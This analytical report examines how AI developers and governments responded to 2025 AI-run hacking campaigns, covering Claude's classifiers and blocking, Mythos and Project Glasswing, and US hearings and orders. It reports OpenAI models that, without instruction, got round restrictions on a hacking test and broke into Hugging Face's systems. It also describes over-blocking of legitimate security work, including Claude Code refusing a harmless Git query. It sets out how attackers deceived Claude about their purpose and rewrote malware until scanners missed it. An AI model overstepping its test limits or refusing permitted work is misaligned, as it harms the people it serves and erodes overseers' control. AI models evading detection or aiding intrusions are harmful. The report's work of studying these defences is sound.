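Anthropic wrote in its November report that the investigation had "prompted a significant response". The company improved its classifiers for detecting hacking, began building prototypes to spot autonomous attacks early, and worked on ways to investigate operations spread over many accounts. These measures closely match the methods the group had used to avoid detection.

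The effect of these changes is harder to judge. Logan Graham told Congress a month later that the early-detection systems were still prototypes, and Anthropic gave no figures for how much faster it could now catch such a group. The company would probably have made some improvements anyway, because it had already started work on a new classifier after the extortion campaign.

In February 2026 Anthropic added another kind of safeguard with its model Claude Opus 4.6. Classifiers usually read the text going into and out of a model. The new "probes" monitor the model's internal activity while it composes a response, according to SC Media, a security trade publication. Anthropic's stated reason for its new controls was that attackers might abuse the model's improved hacking skills, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026).

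In June, Guru and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had updated its classifiers and widened its probes using what it learned from the 832 banned accounts, which included the espionage group's. They were also developing ways to detect behavior much like that in the espionage campaign: long autonomous runs, decisions by the AI to change course during an attack, and the use of outside tools through the Model Context Protocol.

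### Blocking requests, and the cost of blocking

Banning an account stops the attacker's next attack but not the one that exposed them, which blocking requests can stop. Anthropic introduced automatic blocking of prohibited and high-risk hacking requests with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. The company explained in its launch announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, that it wanted to test these safeguards on a weaker model before releasing anything as capable as Claude Mythos Preview.

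In June, Guru and colleagues listed the blocking among the safeguards their findings had shaped. Both explanations may be true, but the April one deserves more weight, because Anthropic gave it when it introduced the measure and because the June paper was partly meant to show how useful the threat research had been.

Blocking individual requests would probably have hampered the extortionist more than the spies. Guru and colleagues gave ransomware development and mass exfiltration as examples of what such blocking stops, and few legitimate users ask for ransom notes. The espionage group's activity looked suspicious mainly when somebody examined its accounts together, so screening requests one at a time could easily have missed much of it.

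The difficulty is that hacking knowledge is "dual-use", meaning attackers and defenders both need it. A tester who has found a possible flaw in a hospital's server may ask a model for code that exploits it, to confirm the flaw is real before the hospital pays for a repair. A thief would send the same request. Security Boulevard's *As Capabilities Advance Quickly OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risk* (2025) quotes OpenAI making this point about its own models.

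Even an accurate classifier can block far more defenders than attackers, because defenders outnumber attackers. Suppose one security request in a thousand comes from an attacker, and a classifier catches 95 percent of those while wrongly flagging 2 percent of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would block 950 malicious and 19,980 legitimate ones, or about 21 legitimate requests for each malicious one. No developer has published the real figures, but the imbalance persists unless false positives are very rare or attackers are very common.

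Some of the blocked requests are harmless. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) described asking Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in some new settings in Git, a program that tracks changes to code. Claude Code refused and cited Anthropic's rules on hacking. Anthropic had predicted in February that real-time blocking would cause "friction for legitimate research and some defensive work".

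### Checking who is asking

Anthropic launched its Cyber Verification Program alongside Opus 4.7 so that security professionals could apply for looser safeguards. The program lets Anthropic consider the person when the request can't show whether they are an attacker. Both 2025 operators had lied to Claude about their purpose, so this change best fits what went wrong, although Anthropic's stated reason for it at launch was the new blocking, not the campaigns.

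The programme began with one level of access. Since October 2026 it has had three, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malware and confirming flaws. Individuals can apply with a government identity document, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- **Red Team Access** covers authorised break-ins and the writing of attack tools. It is only for organisations, which must supply evidence such as professional accreditation, and it allows up to 75 users.
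- **Specialized Access** covers attack tests on systems such as power grids and the networks that move money between banks. Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government and allows up to 25 users.

Anthropic still forbids extortion and the mass destruction of data at every level. It generally requires members to let it keep their data so it can watch for misuse. It admits that its safeguards still sometimes block work that a member's level allows.

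A company that passes an identity check can still have a dishonest employee or have its login details stolen, which may be why Anthropic also sets rules on members' own security. The checks may also make it harder for a skilled volunteer without accreditation to get attack tools than for a large firm.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not release to the public. The model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw was 27 years old and was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

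Anthropic gave the model to a limited group under the name Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The partners were to find and fix flaws before attackers had similarly capable models.

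Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it formed the project "because of capabilities we've observed" in its model. The company mentioned hacking by China and other states in general terms, but neither of the 2025 campaigns. The campaigns may have made Anthropic more cautious by showing that spies would use whatever it released, but a model that finds flaws in every major browser would have worried a security team anyway.

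Outsiders largely accepted that the danger was real. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Willison (2026) supported the restriction. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, found that the model could exploit poorly defended systems and thought that more models with such abilities were likely. But restricting a model works only if the companies with access to it are secure. *Anthropic’s Mythos Preview* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy SingerLewak, mentions reports of unauthorised access that April involving an outside vendor, which Anthropic had not named by the end of the month.

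The restriction did not last long. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations to the project, many of them in power, water and health care. It also wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release. A week later it publicly released Fable 5, which runs on the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5.

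Anthropic's Fable 5 passes many requests about hacking to an older, weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, who said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that some legitimate work would also go to the weaker model. Anthropic had said on 2 June that it needed safeguards that were both strong and precise. It probably released Fable 5 with strong safeguards and hoped to make them more precise later.

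By August, Anthropic had found a third way to share the model's skills. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos 5 in the background and give the customer only a finished result, such as a suggested repair. Because the customer cannot ask the model for anything else, this avoids much of the dual-use problem, but it suits routine repairs better than open-ended research.

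Anthropic reported in September that it had found no one using Fable or Mythos for malicious hacking, though attackers had continued to misuse its other models. This is encouraging, but it covers only what Anthropic detected. Attackers also have little reason to try to get past the safeguards on a stronger model if a less restricted one meets their needs.

### Why keep releasing such models?

Anthropic asked at the end of its November report why it should keep developing models that can be misused for attacks. It answered that the abilities that let Claude carry out attacks also make it "crucial for cyber defense". Glasswing later gave this argument much better support, as its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June.

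One objection is that defenders could have these benefits without a public release. Glasswing showed that a developer can give a model to software makers and hospitals while withholding it from everyone else. Finding a flaw also protects nobody until somebody repairs it, and Anthropic conceded in June that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. Hansen (2025), in *Testimony of Royal Hansen*, told Congress on Google's behalf that attackers need only one success while defenders have no margin for error, but expected AI to reverse that imbalance.

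Anthropic replied that a small programme cannot reach enough people in time. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, and that many rivals would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Security Boulevard's *The Wall Around Claude 4.7 Does Not Extend to Dread* (2026) likewise argues that one company's restrictions do not bind the criminal market.

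This is a good argument for helping defenders quickly but a weaker one for general release, since every developer can say the same about its competitors and all of them can then release. Anthropic also earns money from each release, so it has a financial incentive to judge the safeguards good enough. The case for the public version of Mythos depends on whether its safeguards work, and outsiders have little evidence about that beyond Anthropic's own reports.

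### OpenAI and Google

On 10 December 2025, 27 days after Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, OpenAI announced that it would plan as though each new model could reach the "High" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for ranking dangerous abilities. The disclosure may have influenced this decision, but OpenAI also had its own evidence that its models were getting better at hacking. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that their scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, rose from 27 percent in August to 76 percent in November. The later score came from a model specialised in coding, which may explain part of the rise, but the result was still cause for concern.

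OpenAI first applied the High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* describes this as a precaution, taken without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. The safeguards included automated monitoring and training the model to refuse plainly malicious requests. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also offered $10 million in free use to developers working on defence.

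OpenAI introduced a vetting scheme with the same model, two months before Anthropic introduced its own. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes how security workers can gain access for riskier tasks, and warns that the monitors may affect legitimate work while the company adjusts them. In April OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions on defensive work. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model built specifically for defensive cybersecurity* reports that a few hundred verified users were to get it first and thousands later. SiliconANGLE (2026) interpreted this as part of a wider move among developers from restricting what a model can do to checking who uses it.

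The two companies reached similar arrangements within a few months. They faced the same dual-use problem and were competing for the same customers, so neither needed the 2025 campaigns as a reason to adopt these arrangements.

Google's measures have an even weaker link to the campaigns. Hansen told Congress in December 2025 about Big Sleep, an AI system that looks for unknown flaws, and CodeMender, an agent that repairs them. Google had introduced Big Sleep in 2024, before either campaign. In one case it found a flaw that attackers already knew about and meant to use, and Google got it reported in time. Hansen also described new guidance on securing AI agents, citing the general risks of agents. By then, Google's own researchers had seen malware that calls on AI models, so the company did not need Anthropic's report to know that attackers were experimenting with AI.

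### Sharing what they learn about attackers

When Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign, it shared information about it with other leading developers under agreements it already had. In December, Graham asked Congress for stronger channels for sharing threat information between AI developers and the US government, modelled on those used in industries such as energy.

Guru and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic was routinely sharing indicators and findings with partners in government and industry. They had contributed results to Verizon's annual report on data breaches and were talking to MITRE about how its catalogue could cover attacks run by AI agents. If MITRE changes the catalogue, defenders will have common terms for such attacks, and those terms may outlast any agreement between companies.

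Anthropic has also published more technical detail since specialists criticised its November report for lacking it. Its September 2026 report names the malware used by a Russian espionage group, gives a criminal's internet domain and has a section for indicators. The company did not attribute the change to the criticism, but the new report addresses much of it.

A permanent body for the whole industry was only a suggestion. Anthropic said in April that an independent organisation might eventually take over projects like Glasswing. In August developers were still calling for better ways to share threat information.

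### The open letter on a "limited window"

They made that call in an open letter that OpenAI published on 27 August 2026. It begins by warning that "we have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", and predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated within months. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that more than 100 companies were behind the letter.

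Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services signed the warning, as did security companies such as CrowdStrike. The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) lists Visa and Mastercard among the signatories, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) mentions banks and insurers. The number of signatories later passed 150. Rival AI developers and many of the companies that would have to defend against the attacks had publicly agreed that the danger was near. Their agreement comes closer to creating the common knowledge that a fire alarm does than one developer's report about its own product could.

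In OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the text of the letter, the signatories made requests of four groups:

- **All organisations** should treat defence with the urgency of a serious incident and repair their most dangerous weaknesses first.
- **Security companies** should keep testing defences against the strongest AI and help the operators of essential services to install AI tools.
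- **Governments** should pay for defence where hospitals, water utilities and local authorities cannot, improve the sharing of threat information, and impose costs on attackers.
- **AI developers** should provide access to models, money, training and practical help, and make sure that people can trace what AI agents do and who is accountable for them.

The signatories did not cite the extortion campaign, the espionage campaign or any other past incident. Reporters linked the letter to a more recent one. In July, without anyone telling them to, OpenAI models had got round the restrictions on an internal hacking test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company that later signed the letter. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI published its full technical account on 26 August, the day before the letter, and admitted that it could have reacted sooner.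 *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) also described models escaping their test environments as background to the letter.

The letter contains no deadlines, sums of money or binding requirements, and does not say which signatories will provide the help, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*. Some signatories also had products to sell. The password company 1Password, for example, used the occasion to promote its tools for giving AI agents access to systems without revealing the passwords.

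## What did governments change afterwards?

The espionage campaign led to a congressional hearing within five weeks, but the members had no bill to discuss. The US government took bigger steps in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order on testing new AI models and the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two most advanced ones. Most accounts trace these steps to the hacking ability of newer models, especially Claude Mythos Preview. British and European officials also reacted mainly to what new models could do.

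The extortion campaign seems to have had even less effect on governments. Its targets included health-care providers and emergency services, but nobody mentioned it at the hearing. American politicians were already worried about China, which probably helped the Chinese spying operation get their attention.

### The committee's letters

On 26 November 2025, 13 days after Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. The chairmen of the committee and two of its subcommittees, all Republicans, gave the campaign as their reason. They wrote that it showed what a well-resourced, state-sponsored group could do with commercial American AI, even when the developer had strong safeguards and reacted quickly. This is the clearest link between either campaign and a government action.

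The chairmen also wrote to Google and to Quantum XChange, which sells encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. They worried that foreign hackers could use AI to steal encrypted data now and a quantum computer to decrypt it later. The hearing therefore covered quantum and cloud computing as well as AI-run hacking.

In its statement announcing the letters, the House Committee on Homeland Security wrongly described an attack "against the U.S. company", as if the hackers had broken into Anthropic, although the chairmen's letter correctly described about 30 other targets. The confusion persisted at the hearing, where Representative Morgan Luttrell asked whether the attackers might be "sleeping inside the program", and Logan Graham, Anthropic's witness, had to explain that nobody had infiltrated the company. The campaign showed how hard it is for an AI developer to notice what its customers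 are doing, but someone who thinks Anthropic was the victim will want developers to protect their own networks better.

The committee also pointed to two cybersecurity bills that the House had passed in November. One would renew grants that help state and local governments defend their networks, and the other would set up a task force on hackers linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Neither counts as a response to the disclosures, because the grants bill had cleared the committee in September and the task force bill in April. The House had also already passed the task force bill in the previous Congress.

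### A hearing without a bill

The two subcommittees met on 17 December, 34 days after the disclosure. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's transcript, members of both parties accepted Anthropic's account. Josh Brecheen, the Republican chairman of the oversight subcommittee, said the "proof of concept" now existed and predicted more such attacks. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that the report showed how quickly new technology could affect cybersecurity. Nobody asked how Anthropic had arrived at its figure of 80 to 90 percent.

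Some members came close to calling the campaign a warning shot. Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of the cybersecurity subcommittee, asked Graham whether to treat it as an early warning. Graham replied that it was the clearest evidence so far that sophisticated state hackers would seek out AI models, and that future attacks could be larger and use new methods. Ogles ended the hearing by saying that people would look back on this moment and asking, "Did we heed the warning?"

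The members agreed much less about what to do. Democrats mostly argued that the Trump administration had weakened the country's defences by cutting staff, discouraging skilled immigrants and letting China buy advanced chips. LaMonica McIver raised Trump's recent executive order against state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome. Republicans talked more about sharing information with companies and staying ahead of China. Luttrell thought AI was moving too fast for Congress to regulate, and spent a second round of questions on how much electricity data centres use.

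Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, asked what regulation would ensure that commercial AI products had adequate safeguards. Royal Hansen of Google answered by describing his company's voluntary security framework and an industry coalition, and Magaziner's time ran out. Anthropic went a little further in its written statement, supporting "light-touch" rules under which the largest developers would disclose how they assess and reduce national security risks.

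Axios' *Congress wakes up to AI cyber threat* (2025) concluded that members knew AI was about to make cybersecurity much worse but did not know how to stop it. LaCasse's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* reported that they had no concrete legislative proposals to consider. Ogles suggested a bipartisan working group with the witnesses, because without further conversations the promises to share information would be "all platitudes". Five days later, the House Committee on Homeland Security's majority published a summary, *Homeland Republicans Examine Ways to Combat Emerging Cyber Threats* (2025), which quotes the members' warnings about China but does not mention the working group or the dispute over chips.

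So people with the power to act had seen the disclosure and believed it, which meets the third of the five tests. The hearing also meets the fourth, since the chairmen called Anthropic to testify because of the campaign, but it will protect people only if it leads to further action.

### Testing new models

Graham wanted the government to test new models quickly for abilities that matter to national security. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, was already testing Claude models before release under voluntary agreements. Graham asked Congress to authorise the centre permanently in law. He repeated the request in a written answer after the hearing, where he also said Congress should pay for the centre to develop new tests.

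On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that requires several agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defence of secret networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

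This gives the government much of the knowledge Graham wanted it to have, but not the permanent institution. The order does not name CAISI, though the centre's parent body has a consulting role. Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to require a licence for new models. A later president can cancel an executive order without Congress, as Trump did in January 2025 with President Biden's order, which had asked developers to evaluate their models' safety.

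Testing before release would probably not have prevented either of the 2025 campaigns. Both operators used a model that was already on sale and lied about what they were doing. A test can show that a model is able to break into a network, which gives the developer a reason to watch its customers more closely, but it cannot identify which customer will use the model that way.

### Sharing information about attackers

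All four witnesses wanted companies and the government to work together more closely. Graham and the cybersecurity investor Michael Coates put information sharing among their top priorities for the Department of Homeland Security. When Representative Troy Carter asked whether sharing was happening fast enough, Graham said it "should always happen faster and more".

Much of this sharing relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which legally protects companies that share data about threats. The act was due to expire on 30 January 2026. Shri Thanedar, the senior Democrat on the oversight subcommittee, wanted to extend it for ten years, and Hansen and Coates backed a long extension. Congress would have had to consider the act because of the deadline even without Anthropic's report, so a renewal would be poor evidence that the campaign had changed anything.

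In the June order, Trump told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and the operators of essential services. It coordinates the search for software flaws, checks that they are real and helps to distribute fixes. This protects networks against every kind of attacker. But a developer that catches a spy mostly learns about accounts, internet addresses and working habits, which the clearinghouse is not designed to handle.

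Graham's request therefore remained largely unmet. In their open letter on cyber defence in late August, AI developers were still asking governments to improve the sharing of threat information.

### Help for defenders

Coates explained why small organisations were most at risk, citing Verizon's 2025 data breach report. The report found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54 percent of the flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, and that fixes took a median of 32 days. Attackers began exploiting publicly known flaws on a large scale within a median of five days. A hospital with a small IT department could therefore be exposed for weeks even before AI made attackers faster.

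Graham wanted the government to identify the infrastructure that most needed protection and help its operators use AI to defend it. The June order partly does this. Trump gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for network defence, 30 days to issue directives and guidance. These were meant to speed up the defence of federal systems and make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate.

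Money and staff were harder to find. The order provides no new funding. It only tells officials to check whether existing grant programmes have money that could fund developers of AI tools for finding flaws. In the August letter, signatories were still asking governments to fund defence for organisations that could not afford it.

Thompson said CISA had lost hundreds of employees in 2025, and accused the administration of trying illegally to fire the staff who work with companies. The June order does not restore those jobs, but it expands recruitment of security specialists through the US Tech Force, which brings people from private companies into government for short periods. At the December hearing, Representative James Walkinshaw had argued that the programme's short-term hiring would not repair the damage to the government's ability to recruit and keep technical experts.

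### Chips for China

The administration did the opposite of what Graham asked on chips. Shortly before the hearing, Trump agreed to let the American company Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China. Magaziner asked why the United States would do this only months after Chinese state hackers had used an American model in cyberattacks, and no witness defended the decision. Ogles said only that the country had to work out what to share and what to hold back, and that a public hearing was probably the wrong place to discuss it.

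Graham credited the existing chip restrictions with making the hackers depend on Claude, and argued that this dependence had let Anthropic catch them. He said that if China could train equally capable models, its hackers could use those, and American companies "simply won't see the attacks coming". In his written answer after the hearing, he called chip restrictions the country's most important structural safeguard.

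The argument is sound but incomplete, because the restrictions had not kept capable models out of attackers' reach. In July 2026 the British and American governments' testers published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to let anyone download it. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the model took over a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. Its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. Chip restrictions may preserve that gap for a while, but Anthropic already cannot see hackers who run such a model privately.

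### What outside experts proposed

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, published *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* four days after the disclosure. It noted that the espionage group had exploited ordinary weaknesses, such as systems without the latest updates. Good security practice still worked, so the institute wanted Congress to keep the 2015 information-sharing act and the grants for state and local governments. It also recommended testing models together with the kind of software the attackers had built around Claude. Testing a model without such software could make it look safer than it is, because Claude Code could not have run the campaign by itself.

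IAPS also recommended "differential access", or giving defenders the most capable AI before others get it. Anthropic later did a version of this with Project Glasswing, and OpenAI did with vetted access, though there is no sign that the memo influenced them. Under the June order, developers can also work with officials to choose which trusted partners get a new model early.

Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun*, published in January 2026, emphasises funding. Its recommendations include paying for AI-based defences at hospitals and schools, raising security standards in essential industries, and helping poorer countries protect themselves. Following them would have required an administration that was cutting cybersecurity spending to change direction.

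The Just Security article also warns that hackers will turn to models they can download and run themselves, where no developer can cut them off. It proposes that China require stronger safeguards in its own models at the same time, since neither country wants criminals or terrorists to use AI against it. But that common interest does not cover state espionage, and China had denied any part in this campaign. The article adds that without Chinese safeguards, Trump's decision on chips would help China produce unsafe models faster and in greater numbers.

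None of these measures would have settled whether Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign was accurate. A later article on the legal website Lawfare proposes an independent AI Security Review Board, with full-time members from government, industry and civil society, to investigate the role of AI in real incidents, beginning with cyberattacks. The proposed board is modeled on an earlier US board that reviewed major cyber incidents to learn lessons from them. If such a board had existed in 2025, it could have carried out the outside audit that Anthropic's account still needs.

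### Why Trump signed the June order

Trump's order was a change of direction. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the administration had spent its first year dismantling Biden's AI safety measures, and Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The change came in the spring, after Anthropic announced Mythos, rather than soon after the December hearing.

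On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the White House was considering an order that would require developers to show that new models were safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) gives Mythos as an example of the models he meant. The payments news site PYMNTS cited a Wall Street Journal report that Mythos and other powerful systems had prompted the discussions.

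Officials then argued about who should lead. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent, the Treasury secretary, thought a senior White House cyber official was responding to Mythos too slowly. The argument may explain why the clearinghouse went to the Treasury, which is not known for expertise in AI or hacking. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also attributes the choice to concern about banks and to Bessent's efforts. It notes that the departments with most of the technical knowledge have only consulting roles in the clearinghouse.

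The plan became weaker before Trump signed it. An earlier draft would have let developers volunteer models for testing up to 90 days before release. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump called off a signing ceremony on 21 May while invited executives were on their way, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. The order he signed 12 days later cut this to 30 days. A law firm's analysis on Mondaq (2026) suggests that developers may still find it hard to refuse testing, because refusing could damage their reputation and invite scrutiny.

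The order does not name any incident, company or model. It refers only to "new national security considerations" that come with advanced AI. Mondaq's analysis says the order was prompted by models that could find and exploit serious flaws by themselves, and names Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. It does not mention either of the 2025 campaigns.

The measures in the order also fit Mythos better than the 2025 campaigns. A clearinghouse for software flaws is an obvious response to a model that has just found thousands of them, but the operators in both campaigns relied mostly on known techniques. An order inspired by the espionage campaign would probably have dealt with how developers detect misuse and whom they tell about it. Trump's order does not call for developers to monitor their customers or report hackers to the government.

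One section of Trump's order describes what the 2025 operators did. It tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including those who use AI agents to take data unlawfully. That could matter to someone like the extortionist if the police can identify and arrest them, but it is much less of a threat to hackers working for the Chinese government from inside China. The order creates no new crimes, because existing laws already covered both campaigns.

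The disclosure that Chinese spies were using Claude may still have made officials more willing to believe Anthropic when it said Mythos was dangerous. But the published accounts of how the order came about start with Mythos, and the administration had other reasons to want more testing. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, published before Anthropic disclosed either campaign, had already called for evaluating the most advanced models for national security risks, including hacking.

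### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department went much further and told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented and notes that it applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

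The reasons are harder to establish than those for the June order, partly because the government did not publish its letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) pointed out. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed official blames Anthropic for its response to problems with Fable 5 and says the dispute had destroyed trust. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the trigger was reportedly the ability to find critical flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Both explanations could be true, since a fault in the safeguards matters more when the model is better at hacking.

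The legal basis for the restrictions is the closest thing to a link with the espionage campaign. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the Commerce Department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China. Stopping Chinese intelligence from using Claude would be a natural response to what Anthropic had disclosed in November. But the department did not explain which military-intelligence uses it feared, and it shut out allies as well as China. It also restricted only the newest models, although the spies had used a much older one.

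Woodward and Rogoyski begin their article with the November disclosure and the June restrictions, which they call "two events, seven months apart", but they do not claim that one caused the other. They worry that countries without advanced AI companies may come to depend on American models for defence and then lose them without warning, as businesses and government users in allied countries temporarily did in June. The restrictions certainly took powerful tools away from defenders, and may also have kept them from some attackers.

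### Britain and the European Union

Before either campaign, Britain already had the kind of government institute for testing advanced models that Graham wanted for the United States. In spring 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview solved expert-level hacking exercises 73 percent of the time and was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model struggled against a network with strong, active defences. Csernatoni and Pawlak argue in *Autonomous Cyber Operations and Europe’s Governance Gap* that these results, along with Anthropic's decision to withhold the model, show that the line between AI that assists hackers and AI that hacks by itself is blurring.

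On 30 March, before Mythos, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told defenders to prepare for advanced AI. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary of its evidence, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress in a simulated attack on a large organisation to completing more than half of it over 18 months of tests, and a full attempt cost about £65. The centre also said the models' attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect. It had forecast more AI-aided hacking as early as May 2025, so it would probably have issued this warning without Anthropic's disclosures.

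By May, Britain was also developing a review process in which several government bodies would check that models met safety standards. PYMNTS reported that the American process could resemble it. British officials had been testing models for years, so the British process looks like a continuation of their earlier policy.

The European Union had a different problem, because the models that worried it belonged to American companies. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that on 1 June, the day before Trump signed his order, the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic that gave it access to Mythos. The article attributes the concern in both Brussels and Washington to the model's launch in April. The disclosures cannot have caused the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, either, because it dates from 2024. On 12 June, the US government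 restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models.

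## How soon did such attacks become common?

On 10 September 2026, 301 days after it disclosed the espionage campaign, Anthropic reported that spies, criminals and political activists were all attacking in much the same way. By the end of that autumn, British, American and Japanese authorities had seen signs of a sharp rise in attacks run by AI. Defenders therefore had about ten months' notice of the general rise, but much less notice of the next attacks of this kind, since the cases in Anthropic's September report begin in December 2025.

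### Every class of attacker

In the espionage campaign, AI agents carried out most of the attack while people supervised. Anthropic wrote in its September report that this operating model had "now proliferated across every class of actors we investigated": suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money and individuals with political motives.

Anthropic's sentence would be true even if the company had found only one example from each class. It gave no total, and it cautioned that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found. The report is good evidence that very different people could run such attacks, but it gives little indication of how many did. Even among the 832 banned accounts in Anthropic's earlier study, few had used Claude to move around inside a victim's network.

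In the longest case, Anthropic thought the spies' methods and targets were consistent with Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state hacking group. The spies targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. That count includes organisations that appeared only in the spies' plans or scans, so Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, overstated the campaign's reach by writing that it "hit" more than 20. The confirmed thefts were still serious: mail records from at least eight organisations, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

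Agents set up the group's phishing sites, sent the emails and watched for people who fell for them. They also checked whether security products recognised the group's malware, and rewrote it until the products no longer did. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the agents' standing instructions, although Anthropic also wrote that Claude moved through victims' networks "under the actor's direction". Outsiders can check this case better than the 2025 campaigns, because two months earlier Microsoft had described one of the group's methods, an attack on hotel guests through the hotels' Wi-Fi.

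The second case involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One of them broke into a company that runs software for other businesses and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, which keep people logged in, from over 40 corporate tenants (organisations' separate areas in a shared cloud service) in about 34 hours. Anthropic wrote that "AI agents performed nearly all of the work."

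That is about one set of tokens a minute, and an ordinary script can copy a database much faster. It is unclear whether the 34 hours cover the whole break-in or only the copying. The agents were more impressive at finding their way around systems that the criminals often did not understand. An operator would set a general goal, such as using a stolen login or fetching data from a list of targets, and leave the details to the AI. In another of the affiliates' intrusions, a single stolen developer's token led to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

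These criminals resemble the extortionist of 2025 more than the Chinese spies. But the extortionist apparently attacked organisations one at a time, whereas the affiliates reached many at once by breaking into a shared supplier. They also stole the keys that victims' own programs used to access AI models. An attacker using such a key looks like a paying customer to the model's developer, and the affiliates ran attacks with one for about three weeks.

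The third case is a Chinese-speaking group that probably worked from Changsha, in Hunan province. Otto attributed the group's search for unknown flaws to two undergraduates, but Anthropic identified several operators, two of them students. One of the students already had professional experience from an internship at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another.

The group had agents searching around the clock for flaws that software makers did not know about. The agents examined the software inside network devices, guessed where it might be weak, wrote code to exploit those weaknesses and tested it in the group's laboratory. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible such flaws in a month. Anthropic did not say how many proved real, though it reported that the group had confirmed several in a major security product.

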